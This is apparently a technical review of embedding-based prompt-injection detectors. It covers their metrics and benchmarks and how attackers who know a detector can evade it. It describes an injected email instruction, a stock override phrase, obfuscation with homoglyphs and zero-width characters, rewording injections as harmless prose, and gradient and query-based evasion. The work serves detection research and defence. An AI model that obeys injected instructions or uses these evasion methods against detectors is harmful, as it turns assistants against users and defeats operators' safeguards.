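# Embedding-based prompt-injection detection against attackers who know the detector

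## Embedding-based detectors and attackers who know them

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker puts an instruction into text that the model will read, and the model follows it instead of instructions from the user or the software's operator. A detector is a classifier that labels a text as injection or benign before the language model acts on it. Many detectors classify a text using its embedding, the vector a neural network uses to represent it. These detectors are small and fast, and many score well on collections of known attacks. But most of those attacks were written without the detector in mind, whereas a real attacker can study the detector first.

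A woman asks her email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. In one of them, a gardening club announces its spring plant sale and asks any assistant summarising the message to end with a line praising tomatoes. If the summary ends with that line, the club has injected an instruction. The injection is indirect because it reached the model inside an email. Documents, web pages and the output of software tools can also carry indirect injections. In a direct injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model.

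*Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2024) traces the problem to the way language models receive data and instructions in one stream. The model tends to carry out any sentence that looks like an instruction, wherever it came from. The paper compares this with a rule in some operating systems that a region of memory may hold data or executable code, but never both. On this account, the tomatoes already count as a security failure, because the fault lies in where the instruction came from, not in what it asks for. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025), which describes Meta's open-source protection software for AI agents, gives a more damaging example, in which a travel-planning agent reads a doctored review page and could then send the user's chat history to a stranger's server.

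### From text to verdict

Prompt Guard, which Meta published for anyone to download, is a convenient example of how a detector processes text. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. In the model card for *Prompt Guard 86M*, Meta gives a limit of 512 tokens at a time and recommends splitting longer texts into segments and scanning them in parallel.

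A large table then supplies a vector for each token. In Prompt Guard, this table has 192 million parameters, while the layers after it have only 86 million. Those layers adjust each token's vector based on the surrounding tokens, so "ignore" gets different vectors in a sentence about traffic noise and a sentence about a model's instructions. The network then combines the token vectors into a single vector for the whole text, called the embedding, often by averaging them or by taking the vector of a special first token. Texts with similar meaning and use tend to have embeddings that are close together, which is why a classifier can learn a boundary between injections and ordinary text. The classifier cannot use any information that the tokens and layers fail to carry into the embedding.

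The classifier turns the embedding into a score. In the simplest case it multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · e(x) + b)))

Here e(x) is the embedding of the text x, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The operator picks a threshold t, and the detector flags the text if s(x) is at least t.

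Meta gives sample scores for Prompt Guard. A request for a poem scores about 0.00001, and a stock phrase telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions scores 0.99994. The gap is smaller between tool outputs. A message reporting a successful login scores 0.024, while a version with an instruction to send the user to another site for a password reset scores 0.969. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the password message. If an operator raises the threshold to 0.98 to reduce false alarms, the same message gets through. An attacker therefore only needs to get an injection's score just under the threshold.

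LlamaFirewall uses the second version of Prompt Guard to scan incoming pages and keeps flagged pages out of the language model's context. If the detector misses a malicious page, Chennabasappa and colleagues write, the agent may adopt the attacker's goal. A second monitor then has to catch the attack by checking the agent's reasoning for signs that it has departed from the user's task.

### Recall, false positives and AUC

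At a given threshold, a detector's recall is the share of injections it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of benign texts it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate, does away with the threshold. It equals the chance that a random injection scores above a random benign text, with ties counting half:

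AUC = P(s(injection) > s(benign)) + ½ P(s(injection) = s(benign))

Random guessing gets an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. AUC is popular because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but this can also make it misleading. It averages recall over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, and the range from 0 to 1%, where most operators would have to run a detector, is only one hundredth of that. A detector that caught no injections until it had flagged 1% of benign texts, and caught every one after that, would still have an AUC of 0.99.

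Prompt Guard is a similar case. The model card for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* lists an AUC of 0.987 for the first version, but a recall of only 21.2% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The second version has an AUC of 0.998 and a recall of 97.5%. (Chennabasappa and colleagues give the second version's AUC as 0.98, most likely a slip.) AUC rose by about 0.01, while recall more than quadrupled. Meta credits a new training objective that penalises overconfident scores on benign texts. The benchmark is private, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

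Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, distinguish ranking injections above benign texts from deciding what to block under a limit on false positives. A detector can rank well on average and still miss many injections at the threshold needed to keep false positives low, especially if its scores are badly calibrated (for example, if a score of 0.9 does not correspond to a 90% chance of an injection). The two researchers compared detectors built on word statistics, embeddings, hand-written structural signals and fine-tuned networks, and none was best in every setting.

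Low false-positive rates matter because almost all traffic is benign. Among 100,000 benign emails and 100 injections, a detector that performs as the second Prompt Guard did on Meta's benchmark would flag about 98 injections and 1,000 benign emails. Its precision, the share of flagged texts that are injections, would be less than one in ten. Precision depends on the mix of texts as well as on the detector, so a figure from a test set that is half attacks will not hold for an inbox.

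Akinrele and Gowda point to earlier work in which detectors flagged harmless prompts for containing words such as "ignore" or "system". Such false positives are examples of over-defence, in which a detector reacts to wording or form that resembles an attack.

### Frozen embeddings with a conventional classifier

The design that takes the least compute trains an ordinary classifier on vectors from an existing embedding model, whose parameters stay unchanged (hence "frozen"). Ayub and Majumdar (2024), in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, tried this design with 467,057 distinct prompts from public collections, 23.5% of them malicious, and set a fifth aside for testing. They used three embedding models: OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small (1,536 numbers per text) and the open models gte-large (1,024) and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 (384). On each set of vectors they trained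 a logistic regression, the weighted sum described above, and two methods that combine many decision trees, XGBoost and random forest.

The random forest on OpenAI's embeddings performed best, with an AUC of 0.764, a precision of 0.867 and a recall of 0.87. Logistic regression did much worse, with AUCs between 0.608 and 0.637 depending on the embedding. Two-dimensional plots of the vectors also showed no clean split between malicious and benign prompts. The plots are weak evidence, since the two main directions in the data held only about a quarter of its variation, but the logistic regressions used all the dimensions and still produced no good flat boundary. General-purpose embeddings place texts mainly by topic and meaning, and an instruction to an assistant can be about any topic.

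Ayub and Majumdar seem to have averaged precision and recall over both classes, weighted by size, and computed the AUC from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores. Under those assumptions, the reported numbers agree almost to the last digit. If precision and recall described the malicious prompts alone, an AUC below 0.83 would be impossible. If this inference from the arithmetic is right, their best detector caught about 56% of the malicious prompts and flagged about 4% of the benign ones.

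The study's comparison with four ready-made detectors has a similar flaw. One detector has a reported AUC of 0.511, precision of 0.758 and recall of 0.991, but these figures cannot all describe the malicious prompts. So the comparison does not show whether frozen embeddings beat the alternatives. The study covers only direct injections, and no attacker in it tried to evade the classifier.

### Fine-tuned encoders

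An encoder is a network that reads a text and produces its embedding. Developers can train an encoder further on examples of injections and benign texts so that its embeddings reflect the difference between them. Prompt Guard and the detectors from the security company Protect AI are trained this way. Both start from DeBERTa, a family of small open encoders from Microsoft.

The model card for Protect AI's *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* lists an accuracy of 99.93% on the developers' own evaluation set. On 20,000 prompts from datasets not used in training, accuracy falls to 95.25%, with a precision of 91.59% and a recall of 99.74%. Protect AI gives no false-positive rate, but these figures imply that about half of the 20,000 prompts were injections and that the model flagged roughly 9% of the benign ones, which would be far too many for an email filter.

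The first Prompt Guard's recall also varies with the test data, even with the same parameters and no attacker adapting to them. On test data from the same datasets as its training data, Meta reports 99.9% recall for jailbreaks (instructions meant to override a model's safety training) at a 0.4% false-positive rate. On indirect injections from CyberSecEval, a separate security benchmark, recall was 71.4% at a 1.0% false-positive rate. On the private benchmark that Meta later built for the second version, recall was the 21.2% already mentioned, at a 1% false-positive rate.

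What a detector catches also depends on how it defines an attack. The first Prompt Guard sorted texts into benign, injection and jailbreak, where "injection" covered any out-of-place command addressed to a language model. For text from third parties, Meta's sample code added the probabilities of injection and jailbreak. Meta dropped the injection label in the second version because it had proved "too broad to be useful". The new model flags text as malicious if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions. The gardening club's line about tomatoes only adds a request, so a detector built to this definition would not be expected to flag it, although the email is an indirect injection in the ordinary sense of the term. Chennabasappa and colleagues accept this gap and leave such injections to the monitor that reads the agent's reasoning. Attackers have since got past fine-tuned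 encoders by altering characters and words and by writing injections that read like ordinary text.

### Embedding drift

A third design compares two embeddings. Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, call their method ZEDD and apply it to email assistants. It sets the email under suspicion, x′, beside a clean counterpart, x, and measures how far apart their embeddings point:

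Drift(x, x′) = 1 − (f(x) · f(x′)) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(x′)‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way, so two versions of an email with the same content have a drift near 0, and an added instruction should push the drift up. To set the threshold, ZEDD fits two overlapping bell curves to the drift scores of a large batch of pairs. It treats the curve with lower scores as the clean pairs and the other as the pairs with an injection, then places the threshold where the two are equally likely, subject to a 3% false-positive target.

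The method's weak point is that it needs a clean counterpart for each email. Sekar and colleagues took malicious emails from LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people wrote injections against an email assistant, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite each one without the harmful part. They added about as many pairs in which both emails were clean. A real incoming email has no clean counterpart, so someone has to produce one, for example by having a language model rewrite every message, which exposes that model to the injection too. The drift may also partly measure how heavily the rewriting changed the text. The name "zero-shot" is generous, since the encoders were first fine-tuned on pairs marked as clean or injected.

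The headline result is an accuracy above 93% with false positives below 3%. It holds as an average over the four encoders tested on 51,603 pairs, but not for each of them:

| Encoder | Accuracy | Recall | False positives, as printed | False positives, from precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 90.75% | 81.78% | 1.7% | about 0.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.32% | 94.75% | 5.5% | about 4.1% |
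| Mistral 7B | 95.55% | 94.45% | 2.3% | about 3.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 95.46% | 94.52% | 2.2% | about 3.7% |

The last column is calculated from the precision Sekar and colleagues report and the even split of the test set. It differs from the printed rates, so the figures probably come from more than one run. Both sets of rates average about 2.9%.

No attacker in the test adapted to ZEDD. The LLMail-Inject contestants wrote their emails to get past other people's defences, which still makes the test harder than one on stock phrases. Sekar and colleagues concede that someone could manipulate a prompt to evade ZEDD at the embedding level, and they recommend it as a first line of defence.

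### Probes on activations

The designs so far put a separate model in front of the language model. A probe is instead a small classifier that takes as input the language model's own activations, the vectors its layers compute as it processes text. Activations are also embeddings in a broad sense, but they show how the text was processed by the model the attacker wants to control.

The probe of Abdelnabi and colleagues, called TaskTracker, rests on a subtraction. The system runs the model on the user's request alone and records the activations at the last token. Then it runs the model on the request together with the external text and records them again:

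Δ(x) = h(request + external text) − h(request)

An email that contains only information should leave the model's representation of its task mostly unchanged. An injected instruction adds a task, which shifts the difference between the activations with and without the email in a characteristic direction. To strengthen this signal, the system wraps the input in a prompt that asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, and reads the activations before the model generates any text. The probe is a logistic regression on the difference in activations, and a second version learns a distance between the two sets. The model generates no text in either run, with or without the email, which keeps computation low.

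Abdelnabi and colleagues trained the probe without any attacks, using paragraphs from a question-answering dataset with ordinary extra tasks inserted, such as trivia questions. They tested it on jailbreaks, malicious requests and coding tasks that were absent from its training data. The best layers gave AUCs of 0.99 or more on six language models. The first layer, whose activations represent little more than the words themselves, gave only 0.62 to 0.83 on the five smaller models.

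In one experiment, the probe had to distinguish a question posed as a command to the model from the same question used rhetorically in prose and followed by its answer. In the small model Phi-3 3.8B, the probe could barely separate the two at an early layer (0.577) but did so almost perfectly at a middle layer (0.989). The deeper layers evidently respond to whether a sentence works as an instruction. Word-based detectors, which are prone to over-defence, often miss this distinction.

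On this test set, TaskTracker reached an AUC of 0.996, compared with 0.988 for Prompt Shields, a commercial detector from Microsoft, and 0.974 for Prompt Guard. On a harder private set of about 13,000 texts, with long documents, several languages, odd encodings and subtly worded injections, the AUCs fell to 0.934 for TaskTracker, 0.959 for Prompt Shields and 0.728 for Prompt Guard. After retraining on similar data, TaskTracker rose to 0.989. These AUCs don't show how many injections the TaskTracker probe would catch at a false-positive rate of 1%.

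The design also requires access to the model's activations, which an operator who rents a language model over the internet usually doesn't have. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest running a second, smaller model just for detection, but the probe then loses part of its advantage because it no longer reads the activations of the model under attack.

Unlike most developers, they also tried to defeat their own detector. They wrote two attacks by hand, one presenting the injected text as a step towards the user's task and the other telling the model to lie about having new instructions. Both still produced activations far from those of clean text, but later researchers got past the probes with text optimised against them.

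### How much the attacker knows

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy knows how the whole system works, as long as the key remains secret. This matters because designs leak. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) apply the principle to defences for language models, arguing that evaluators should assume an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power.

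The assumption that attackers know the detector is realistic. The parameters of Prompt Guard and Protect AI's model are public, as are the code for ZEDD and the TaskTracker toolkit, including its trained probes. Meta warns in the first Prompt Guard's model card that the model is "not immune to adaptive attacks" because anyone can download it and build texts that mislead it.

Unlike a cipher, a downloaded detector has no key that its owner can keep secret and replace. The operator can keep secret and change only the threshold and any further training. Meta advises operators to fine-tune Prompt Guard on their own data, mainly to improve accuracy, and this makes the deployed detector somewhat different from the public one. An attacker can still test attacks on the public copy, and those that work may also work on the deployed detector.

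Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker sees the model's parameters and everything it computes. Most importantly, the attacker can compute gradients, which show how a small change in each part of the input would affect the score, and use them to lower it. With black-box access to scores, the attacker submits texts and sees a score for each. Any change that lowers the score is progress, even if the detector still flags the text. With black-box access to verdicts alone, the attacker learns only whether each text was flagged, so a near miss looks the same as a hopeless attempt. The query budget, the number of attempts the attacker may make, matters most at this level.

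These levels describe access to one model, but an attacker has to deal with two, the detector and the language model behind it. The attacker may have every parameter of the detector and know the language model only from its replies, or the other way round. Access can also differ between parts of a detector. In the frozen design, gte-large is open to anyone, while text-embedding-3-small runs on OpenAI's servers and returns only vectors. A random forest has no useful gradient even when all its parameters are known, so the attacker has to search by trial and error.

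An attacker who emails a stranger's assistant may not even learn whether the detector flagged the email, unless the assistant does something visible from outside. Sekar and colleagues assume an attacker who has no access to the parameters and refines emails based on how the system responds, but they did not test ZEDD against such an attacker.

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks written without regard to the detector. An evasion-aware evaluation uses an adaptive attacker, who knows how the detector works and changes the attack to defeat it. Nasr and colleagues complain that most published defences, including LlamaFirewall, have been tested only with static attacks or with general-purpose attack programs that nobody had adjusted to the defence. They also set no tight limit on the attacker's computing budget. A cipher can be secure because breaking it would take more computing power than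 any technology can deliver, but a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day is not secure in that sense.

Most attackers are arguably not this capable. Meta argues that Prompt Guard is worth deploying because less motivated attackers fall back on well-known phrases, which the detector catches easily. Kerckhoffs's principle concerns the protection a defence can guarantee against a capable attacker, regardless of how common such attackers are.

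### The attacker's double task

An attacker's text must get past the detector and also make the language model do what the attacker wants. Meta presents this as a main benefit of a detector, because it limits successful attacks to texts that defeat both Prompt Guard and the language model behind it.

The two halves call for separate measurements. The evasion rate is the share of attacks that the detector passes as benign, whether or not they then work. End-to-end success is the share that pass the detector and also make the language model do what the attacker wants:

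end-to-end success = evasion rate × share of the passed attacks that the model obeys

Suppose an attacker sends 100 injected emails, the detector passes 60, and the assistant follows the instruction in 15 of those. The evasion rate is 60% and the end-to-end success rate is 15%. Researchers call both "attack success rate", and a reader who confuses the two will misjudge the detector.

The last factor in the formula concerns only the attacks that got past the detector, which may be quite unlike the ones it caught. It is therefore wrong to multiply the evasion rate by how often the model obeys injections in general. Obfuscation, for example, is meant to change how an instruction is written so that a detector misses it while the language model still understands it. But a heavily disguised instruction may pass the detector because it no longer resembles an instruction, and the language model may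 miss it for the same reason. Abdelnabi and colleagues expect this of injections hidden in subtle or very short phrasing. Meta describes a similar conflict, in which the elaborate prompts that overcome a model's safety training tend to be easier for Prompt Guard to spot.

The strength of the conflict depends on the detector and the attacker's goal. An attacker may need a long, conspicuous text to overcome safety training, but a plain, polite sentence could be enough to make an assistant praise tomatoes, because safety training doesn't oppose that. The conflict is also weaker when the detector and the language model process text differently, because the attacker can then look for a form of the instruction that a small encoder represents poorly but a large language model interprets correctly. This is harder against a probe on the language model's own activations, because the network the probe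 monitors must also follow the instruction.

Even a probe does not measure whether the model obeys an injected instruction. Abdelnabi and colleagues checked which of their injected tasks the models had carried out and found similar distances for those that succeeded and those that failed. TaskTracker flags an instruction that the model has recognized, whether or not the model follows it. This is sensible for a filter, because an injection that fails on one model may work on a later one. However, the detector's recall then includes many texts that would have done no harm, and a low miss rate may understate the danger of the injections it misses.

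## What tests on fixed sets of obfuscated prompts show

The simplest way to test a detector against obfuscation is to collect a fixed set of disguised injections and count how many it flags. In two 2026 studies, small encoders did so well on such sets that obfuscation seemed to be only a minor problem. However, neither study checked whether the encoders had learned to recognise injected instructions or only the disguise, or included an attacker who tried to evade them.

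### PIDS-Bench

Shire and Kim (2026) tested detectors on 40,479 distinct English prompts in *PIDS-Bench*. The main corpus has 35,000 prompts, slightly more than half of them injections, divided into training, validation and test sets. Five smaller "stress sets" contain prompts that target particular weaknesses, such as disguised attacks or harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Shire and Kim kept every paraphrase and disguised version of a prompt in the same part of the corpus as the original, so no detector could train on a near-copy of a test prompt.

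Shire and Kim trained three detectors of their own. The simplest is a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which count words and word pairs and give more weight to those that few texts contain. The other two are fine-tuned encoders: DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, and a DeBERTa model from the same family as Prompt Guard. They trained each encoder five times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

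The paper states that its attacker is static and draws injections from six fixed types. No language model reads the prompts, so the benchmark's miss rates measure how often injections evade detection, not how often they would succeed against a model.

The obfuscated set consists of 405 injections from the test set that use digits in place of letters in key words, look-alike characters from other alphabets (homoglyphs), or invisible zero-width characters. All three kinds of disguise also occur in the training data. Shire and Kim ran the same prompts through four public detectors at their default settings, including the injection detector DeBERTa-PI and Meta's general safety classifier, Llama Guard 3.

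| Detector | Recall on all test injections | Recall on obfuscated injections |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | about 97.6% | 96.5% |
| DistilBERT | about 98.8% | 98.8% |
| DeBERTa | about 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Protect AI | 85.8% | 90.6% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 97.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 36.9% | 32.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 42.0% | 48.4% |

The approximate figures are calculated from other numbers that Shire and Kim report. Obfuscation didn't change the recall of the two encoders they trained, and it lowered the word counter's recall by about one percentage point. Three of the four public detectors caught a larger share of the obfuscated injections than of injections in general. If the disguises had hidden the instructions from these detectors, recall should have fallen. The 405 injections may have been easier than average to detect even in plain form, or the disguises may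 have made them easier to detect. Recall on the same injections in plain form would help decide between these explanations, but Shire and Kim don't report it.

Prompt Guard 2's low recall is probably due largely to its narrow definition of an attack, since only about 29% of the benchmark's injections are explicit overrides.

Shire and Kim write that the obfuscated set measures "sensitivity to known perturbations rather than robustness to novel evasion". The set also covers only three kinds of change, whereas *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025) measured evasion with twelve kinds of character change.

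Even so, the result gives a rough minimum for the evasion rate. DeBERTa missed about five of the 405 injections, or 1.3%. An attacker who drew attacks at random from a large pool of the same kind would have an even chance of getting one through after about 52 attempts, and could then send the successful text to everyone who uses the same detector. An attacker who knows the detector can do at least as well, but the benchmark can't measure how much better.

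### False alarms on security-related prompts

The same detectors did much worse on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Shire and Kim collected 1,472 benign prompts about security, system prompts or the behaviour of language models. They took 872 from public collections of conversations and instructions and wrote the other 600 to be especially hard. Two annotators independently checked 200 of the labels and disagreed only once on whether a prompt was benign, so mislabelled attacks cannot explain much of the drop in performance.

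At a threshold of 0.5, DeBERTa flagged 1.2% of the ordinary benign prompts in the test set. It flagged 31.4% of the security-related prompts from public collections and 48.1% of those written for the test. DistilBERT flagged 46.1% and 48.4% of these two security-related groups, respectively.

Shire and Kim then tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in small steps. They wanted an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of at least 0.95 on the main test set and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the 872 public prompts. No threshold met both targets for any of their three detectors in any training run. Among thresholds that met the F1 target, the lowest average false-positive rates were 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for TF-IDF and 27.7% for DistilBERT.

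Moving the threshold helps so little because most scores are close to 0 or 1. In one DeBERTa run, 62.8% of the hard benign prompts scored 0.1 or less and 32.1% scored 0.9 or more, so few fell in the range where a moderate change of threshold would matter. Standard recalibration doesn't help either, because it preserves the order of the scores.

Shire and Kim chose the 10% target as a reference point, and many operators would want a much lower rate. But the benign prompts are a stress test, so 31% is not a forecast for an ordinary inbox. Shire and Kim left Protect AI's detector out of this threshold search. At its default setting, it flagged only 8.3% of the 872 public prompts, but its F1 score was 0.904, and it flagged 41% of the prompts written for the test.

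The TF-IDF detector's learned weights show which words cause its false alarms. "Tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system" all strongly raise the injection score. A request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking scored 0.85, although such a request is meant to prevent attacks.

DeBERTa has no such list of word weights, but its errors also suggest that it responds to the form of the text. Among the public prompts, it flagged 59.1% of those with explicit instruction-like phrasing, such as a request to play a character, and 24.7% of the rest. In another test, Shire and Kim changed the presentation of benign prompts from the hard set. DeBERTa flagged 71.9% when the prompts were wrapped in JSON, 79.6% when text was added around them, and 91.8% when a line resembling a system prompt was put in front, compared with 38.3% of the whole hard set without these changes. Shire and Kim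 intended the changes to preserve meaning, but no independent annotators checked this, and it is most doubtful for the line resembling a system prompt.

Shire and Kim also tried to correct the over-defence by adding 419 benign training examples with security vocabulary. DeBERTa's false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the 600 purpose-written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. The new examples resembled the purpose-written prompts, and DeBERTa apparently learned to recognise that style without learning the general difference between discussing an attack and carrying one out. They did not test whether adding training examples from public conversations would work better.

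Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, found a related problem in language models fine-tuned to resist attacks. When they placed harmless tasks later in a prompt, the models rejected as many as 90% of them, up from below 10%. The models apparently used a task's position as a cue that it was malicious.

### Detecting obfuscation and detecting injection

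If form can trigger a false alarm, it can also produce a correct verdict for the wrong reason. Consider two imaginary detectors, one that flags any text with odd characters and another that flags any text with an injected instruction:

| Text | Detector for odd characters | Detector for injected instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain injection | misses it | flags it |
| Obfuscated injection | flags it | flags it |
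| Plain benign text | passes it | passes it |
| Benign text with odd characters | raises a false alarm | passes it |

A detector that flags suspicious wording and one that flags odd characters both score 100% on a test set made up only of obfuscated injections. Real detectors can also combine the two approaches, flagging a text that has either feature. Shire and Kim's detectors caught nearly all of the plain injections in the main test set, so they don't rely on odd characters alone. But the obfuscated set has no benign texts, so its results can't rule out that the detectors use both approaches.

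Benign texts often contain invisible characters. Persian spelling uses one to keep certain letters apart, and another joins simple emoji into more complex ones. A detector for odd characters will flag a gardening club's newsletter that contains such an emoji, even if the newsletter has no instruction to the assistant.

The training data probably encouraged this shortcut. Shire and Kim had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase every benign prompt, and they describe no step that obfuscated benign text. Odd characters would then have appeared almost only in injections, making them a strong cue during training. This is inferred from how they built the corpus, and nobody has tested it on their detectors.

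The TF-IDF result shows that a detector may need little understanding of the text to do well on this test. TF-IDF treats a word with digits in place of letters as a different word from its ordinary spelling. If the altered word occurs in at least two training texts, it can get its own weight. The detector can therefore learn that the altered word signals an attack without linking it to the original. Akinrele and Gowda likewise found that a word-based detector stayed competitive with fine-tuned encoders on a collection of hard benign prompts.

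In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 datasets of harmful and harmless prompts, several of which contained only harmful or only harmless prompts. A probe can do well on such data by recognising which dataset a prompt comes from. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing, the AUC fell to 0.912. PIDS-Bench keeps near-copies of training prompts out of the test set, but its obfuscated test injections come from the same sources and kinds of transformation as those in training.

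Altering only one class can make a test misleading, as a study of a different type of detector shows. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) examined detectors meant to distinguish machine-written text from human writing. One of them, which scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to its words, had an AUC of 0.752 on unaltered text. When Shill and Nandi inserted zero-width characters into the machine-written texts only, the AUC rose to 0.996. When they altered the human texts as well, it fell to 0.576, not far above random guessing. The detector had been separating altered from unaltered text. At a threshold that flagged 1% of unaltered human texts, it flagged 98% of the altered ones.

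Shill and Nandi tested nine detectors on two collections of text and found 39 combinations of detector and attack in which altering the machine-written texts seemed to improve the AUC. None of these improvements remained significant once they altered both classes. These detectors weren't built to detect prompt injection, so the numbers don't carry over to PIDS-Bench, but the same control would work there. A tester could apply each disguise to benign prompts and check how many more the detector then flags.

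*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a paper on guardrails for AI agents, gives examples of attacks paired with harmless prompts of similar form. In one pair, the attack asks the model to decode a hidden instruction and carry it out, while the harmless prompt asks it to decode a greeting and display it. In another, the attack has words broken up by random characters, and the harmless prompt is a delivery question with an order number that mixes letters and digits. A detector that reacts only to form will get one prompt in each pair wrong.

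Flagging odd characters can still be useful, as long as the operator knows that this is what the system is doing. *ResumeShield* (2026), which looks for injections in job applications, uses one component to report invisible characters and words that mix alphabets, and another to report passages that address the evaluator instead of describing the candidate. The operator can then see whether an application contains an instruction or just unusual formatting. Simple rules can find particular characters exactly, so an embedding adds little to character detection.

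### How an attacker would respond

An attacker who learns that odd characters raise the score will leave them out. The attack then only has to get past the detector's response to wording, which Shire and Kim's other results suggest may be easier. They generated 250 injections in the vocabulary of programming, without trying to evade detection. DistilBERT caught only 43.5% of these on average, compared with 98.8% of the obfuscated injections. TF-IDF still caught 91.6% of the programming injections, so the effect depends on the detector.

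In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) found a similar weakness in public detectors. He tested Protect AI's model and two versions of Prompt Guard 2, varying whether an instruction had harmful wording and whether it stood alone or inside a document. The detectors reacted mainly to harmful wording and much less to the presence of an instruction in a document. Biswas then used a program to reword real injections as innocuous prose, without access to the detectors' internals, and the evasion rate rose close to 100%. The rewording involved no strange characters, so a detector could score well on an obfuscated test set and still have this weakness.

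Obfuscation is also only one way to build an injection. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) distinguishes six mechanisms by which injected text can influence a language model. One is making the text hard to inspect, which includes obfuscation. Others change the text's apparent source, the reason to comply, or the role the model adopts. Damianakis and Psounis assembled 444,498 distinct attack texts from public datasets and classified thousands of them. Contestants in LLMail-Inject, the email-injection contest that Sekar and colleagues drew on, favoured mechanisms that common benchmarks underrepresent, so adaptive attackers evidently use a different mix of attacks than benchmark designers do.

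### The claim of latent embedding collapse

Mashaido and Das (2026), in *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, claim that the embeddings of obfuscated prompts can partly merge with those of clean prompts even when the detector classifies them correctly. They call this "latent embedding collapse". If they are right, a highly accurate detector could have a hidden weakness that an attacker might exploit.

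Mashaido and Das made four classes of text from templates, with 10,000 examples in each. Clean texts are sentences assembled from lists of nouns, verbs and other parts. The prefix and suffix classes add whole or partial instructions before or after such sentences. For the obfuscated class, a program applied a random mixture of homoglyphs, zero-width characters, emoji or punctuation, and fragments of instructions. They then fine-tuned three encoders from the BERT family to sort the texts into the four classes. DistilBERT and BERT-Medium reached 99.3% accuracy, and BERT-Base reached 99.4%.

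This task rewards recognising the disguise even more than PIDS-Bench does, because "obfuscated" is one of the labels the encoders must predict. The clean class has no examples with odd characters. The study didn't run the prompts through a language model either, so it doesn't show whether the obfuscated fragments would work as injections.

To measure how close the classes come to each other, Mashaido and Das define the clean-obfuscated margin:

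δ = min ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖, over all clean prompts x and obfuscated prompts x′

Here φ(x) is the embedding of a prompt, and the bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. For DistilBERT, the margin is 1.02. Mashaido and Das conclude that some obfuscated prompts lie "arbitrarily close" to clean ones despite correct predictions. They also report these average distances, with standard deviations:

| Pair of prompts | Distance between embeddings |
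|---|---|
| Clean and clean | 1.71 ± 0.84 |
| Suffix and suffix | 1.21 ± 0.40 |
| Prefix and prefix | 1.51 ± 0.60 |
| Obfuscated and obfuscated | 3.33 ± 6.23 |
| Clean and obfuscated | 24.34 ± 4.51 |
| Other pairs of different classes | 23.93 to 25.79, each ± 0.17 to 0.23 |

The margin of 1.02 is small compared with 24. It is also less than the average distance between two clean prompts, 1.71, so the closest obfuscated prompt could lie inside the clean cluster. But the margin depends on a single pair, so one mislabelled or misclassified prompt is enough to make it small. With all 10,000 prompts from each class, it would be the smallest of 100 million distances, and adding more prompts could only reduce it or leave it unchanged. The margin therefore can't show whether the classes overlap substantially or a few prompts are in the wrong place.

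The averages and standard deviations are more informative. Suppose that a share p of the obfuscated prompts lies among the clean ones, and the rest form a tight cluster of their own at a distance D. A randomly chosen clean prompt and obfuscated prompt are then about 1.71 apart with probability p, and D apart otherwise. If the small spread within each cluster is ignored, the published figures require:

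(1 − p)D + 1.71p = 24.34

(D − 1.71)√(p(1 − p)) = 4.51

Subtracting 1.71 from both sides of the first equation and dividing the second by the result gives √(p/(1 − p)) = 4.51/22.63, so p is about 3.8% and D is about 25.2. This value of D falls within the range of the distances between the other classes, which the calculation did not use.

The distances among obfuscated prompts provide a second check. Two of these prompts are far apart only if exactly one is in the clean cluster, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Fitting this to the published distance of 3.33 ± 6.23, again with a separation of 25.2, gives a p of about 3.9% and a typical distance within a cluster of about 1.6, similar to that of the other classes.

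Two tight clusters therefore explain both unusual standard deviations. The figure of 6.23 would arise if about 96% of the obfuscated prompts formed an ordinary cluster and 4% fell in the clean cluster, so it does not necessarily indicate "severe latent-space instability", as Mashaido and Das interpret it.

That share is close to the share of obfuscated prompts that the encoder could have misclassified. DistilBERT misclassified 0.7% of all prompts. If the four classes are the same size and all the errors fell in the obfuscated class, it mislabeled 2.8% of the obfuscated prompts. The "collapsed" prompts may therefore be mostly ordinary errors, which the accuracy figure already includes.

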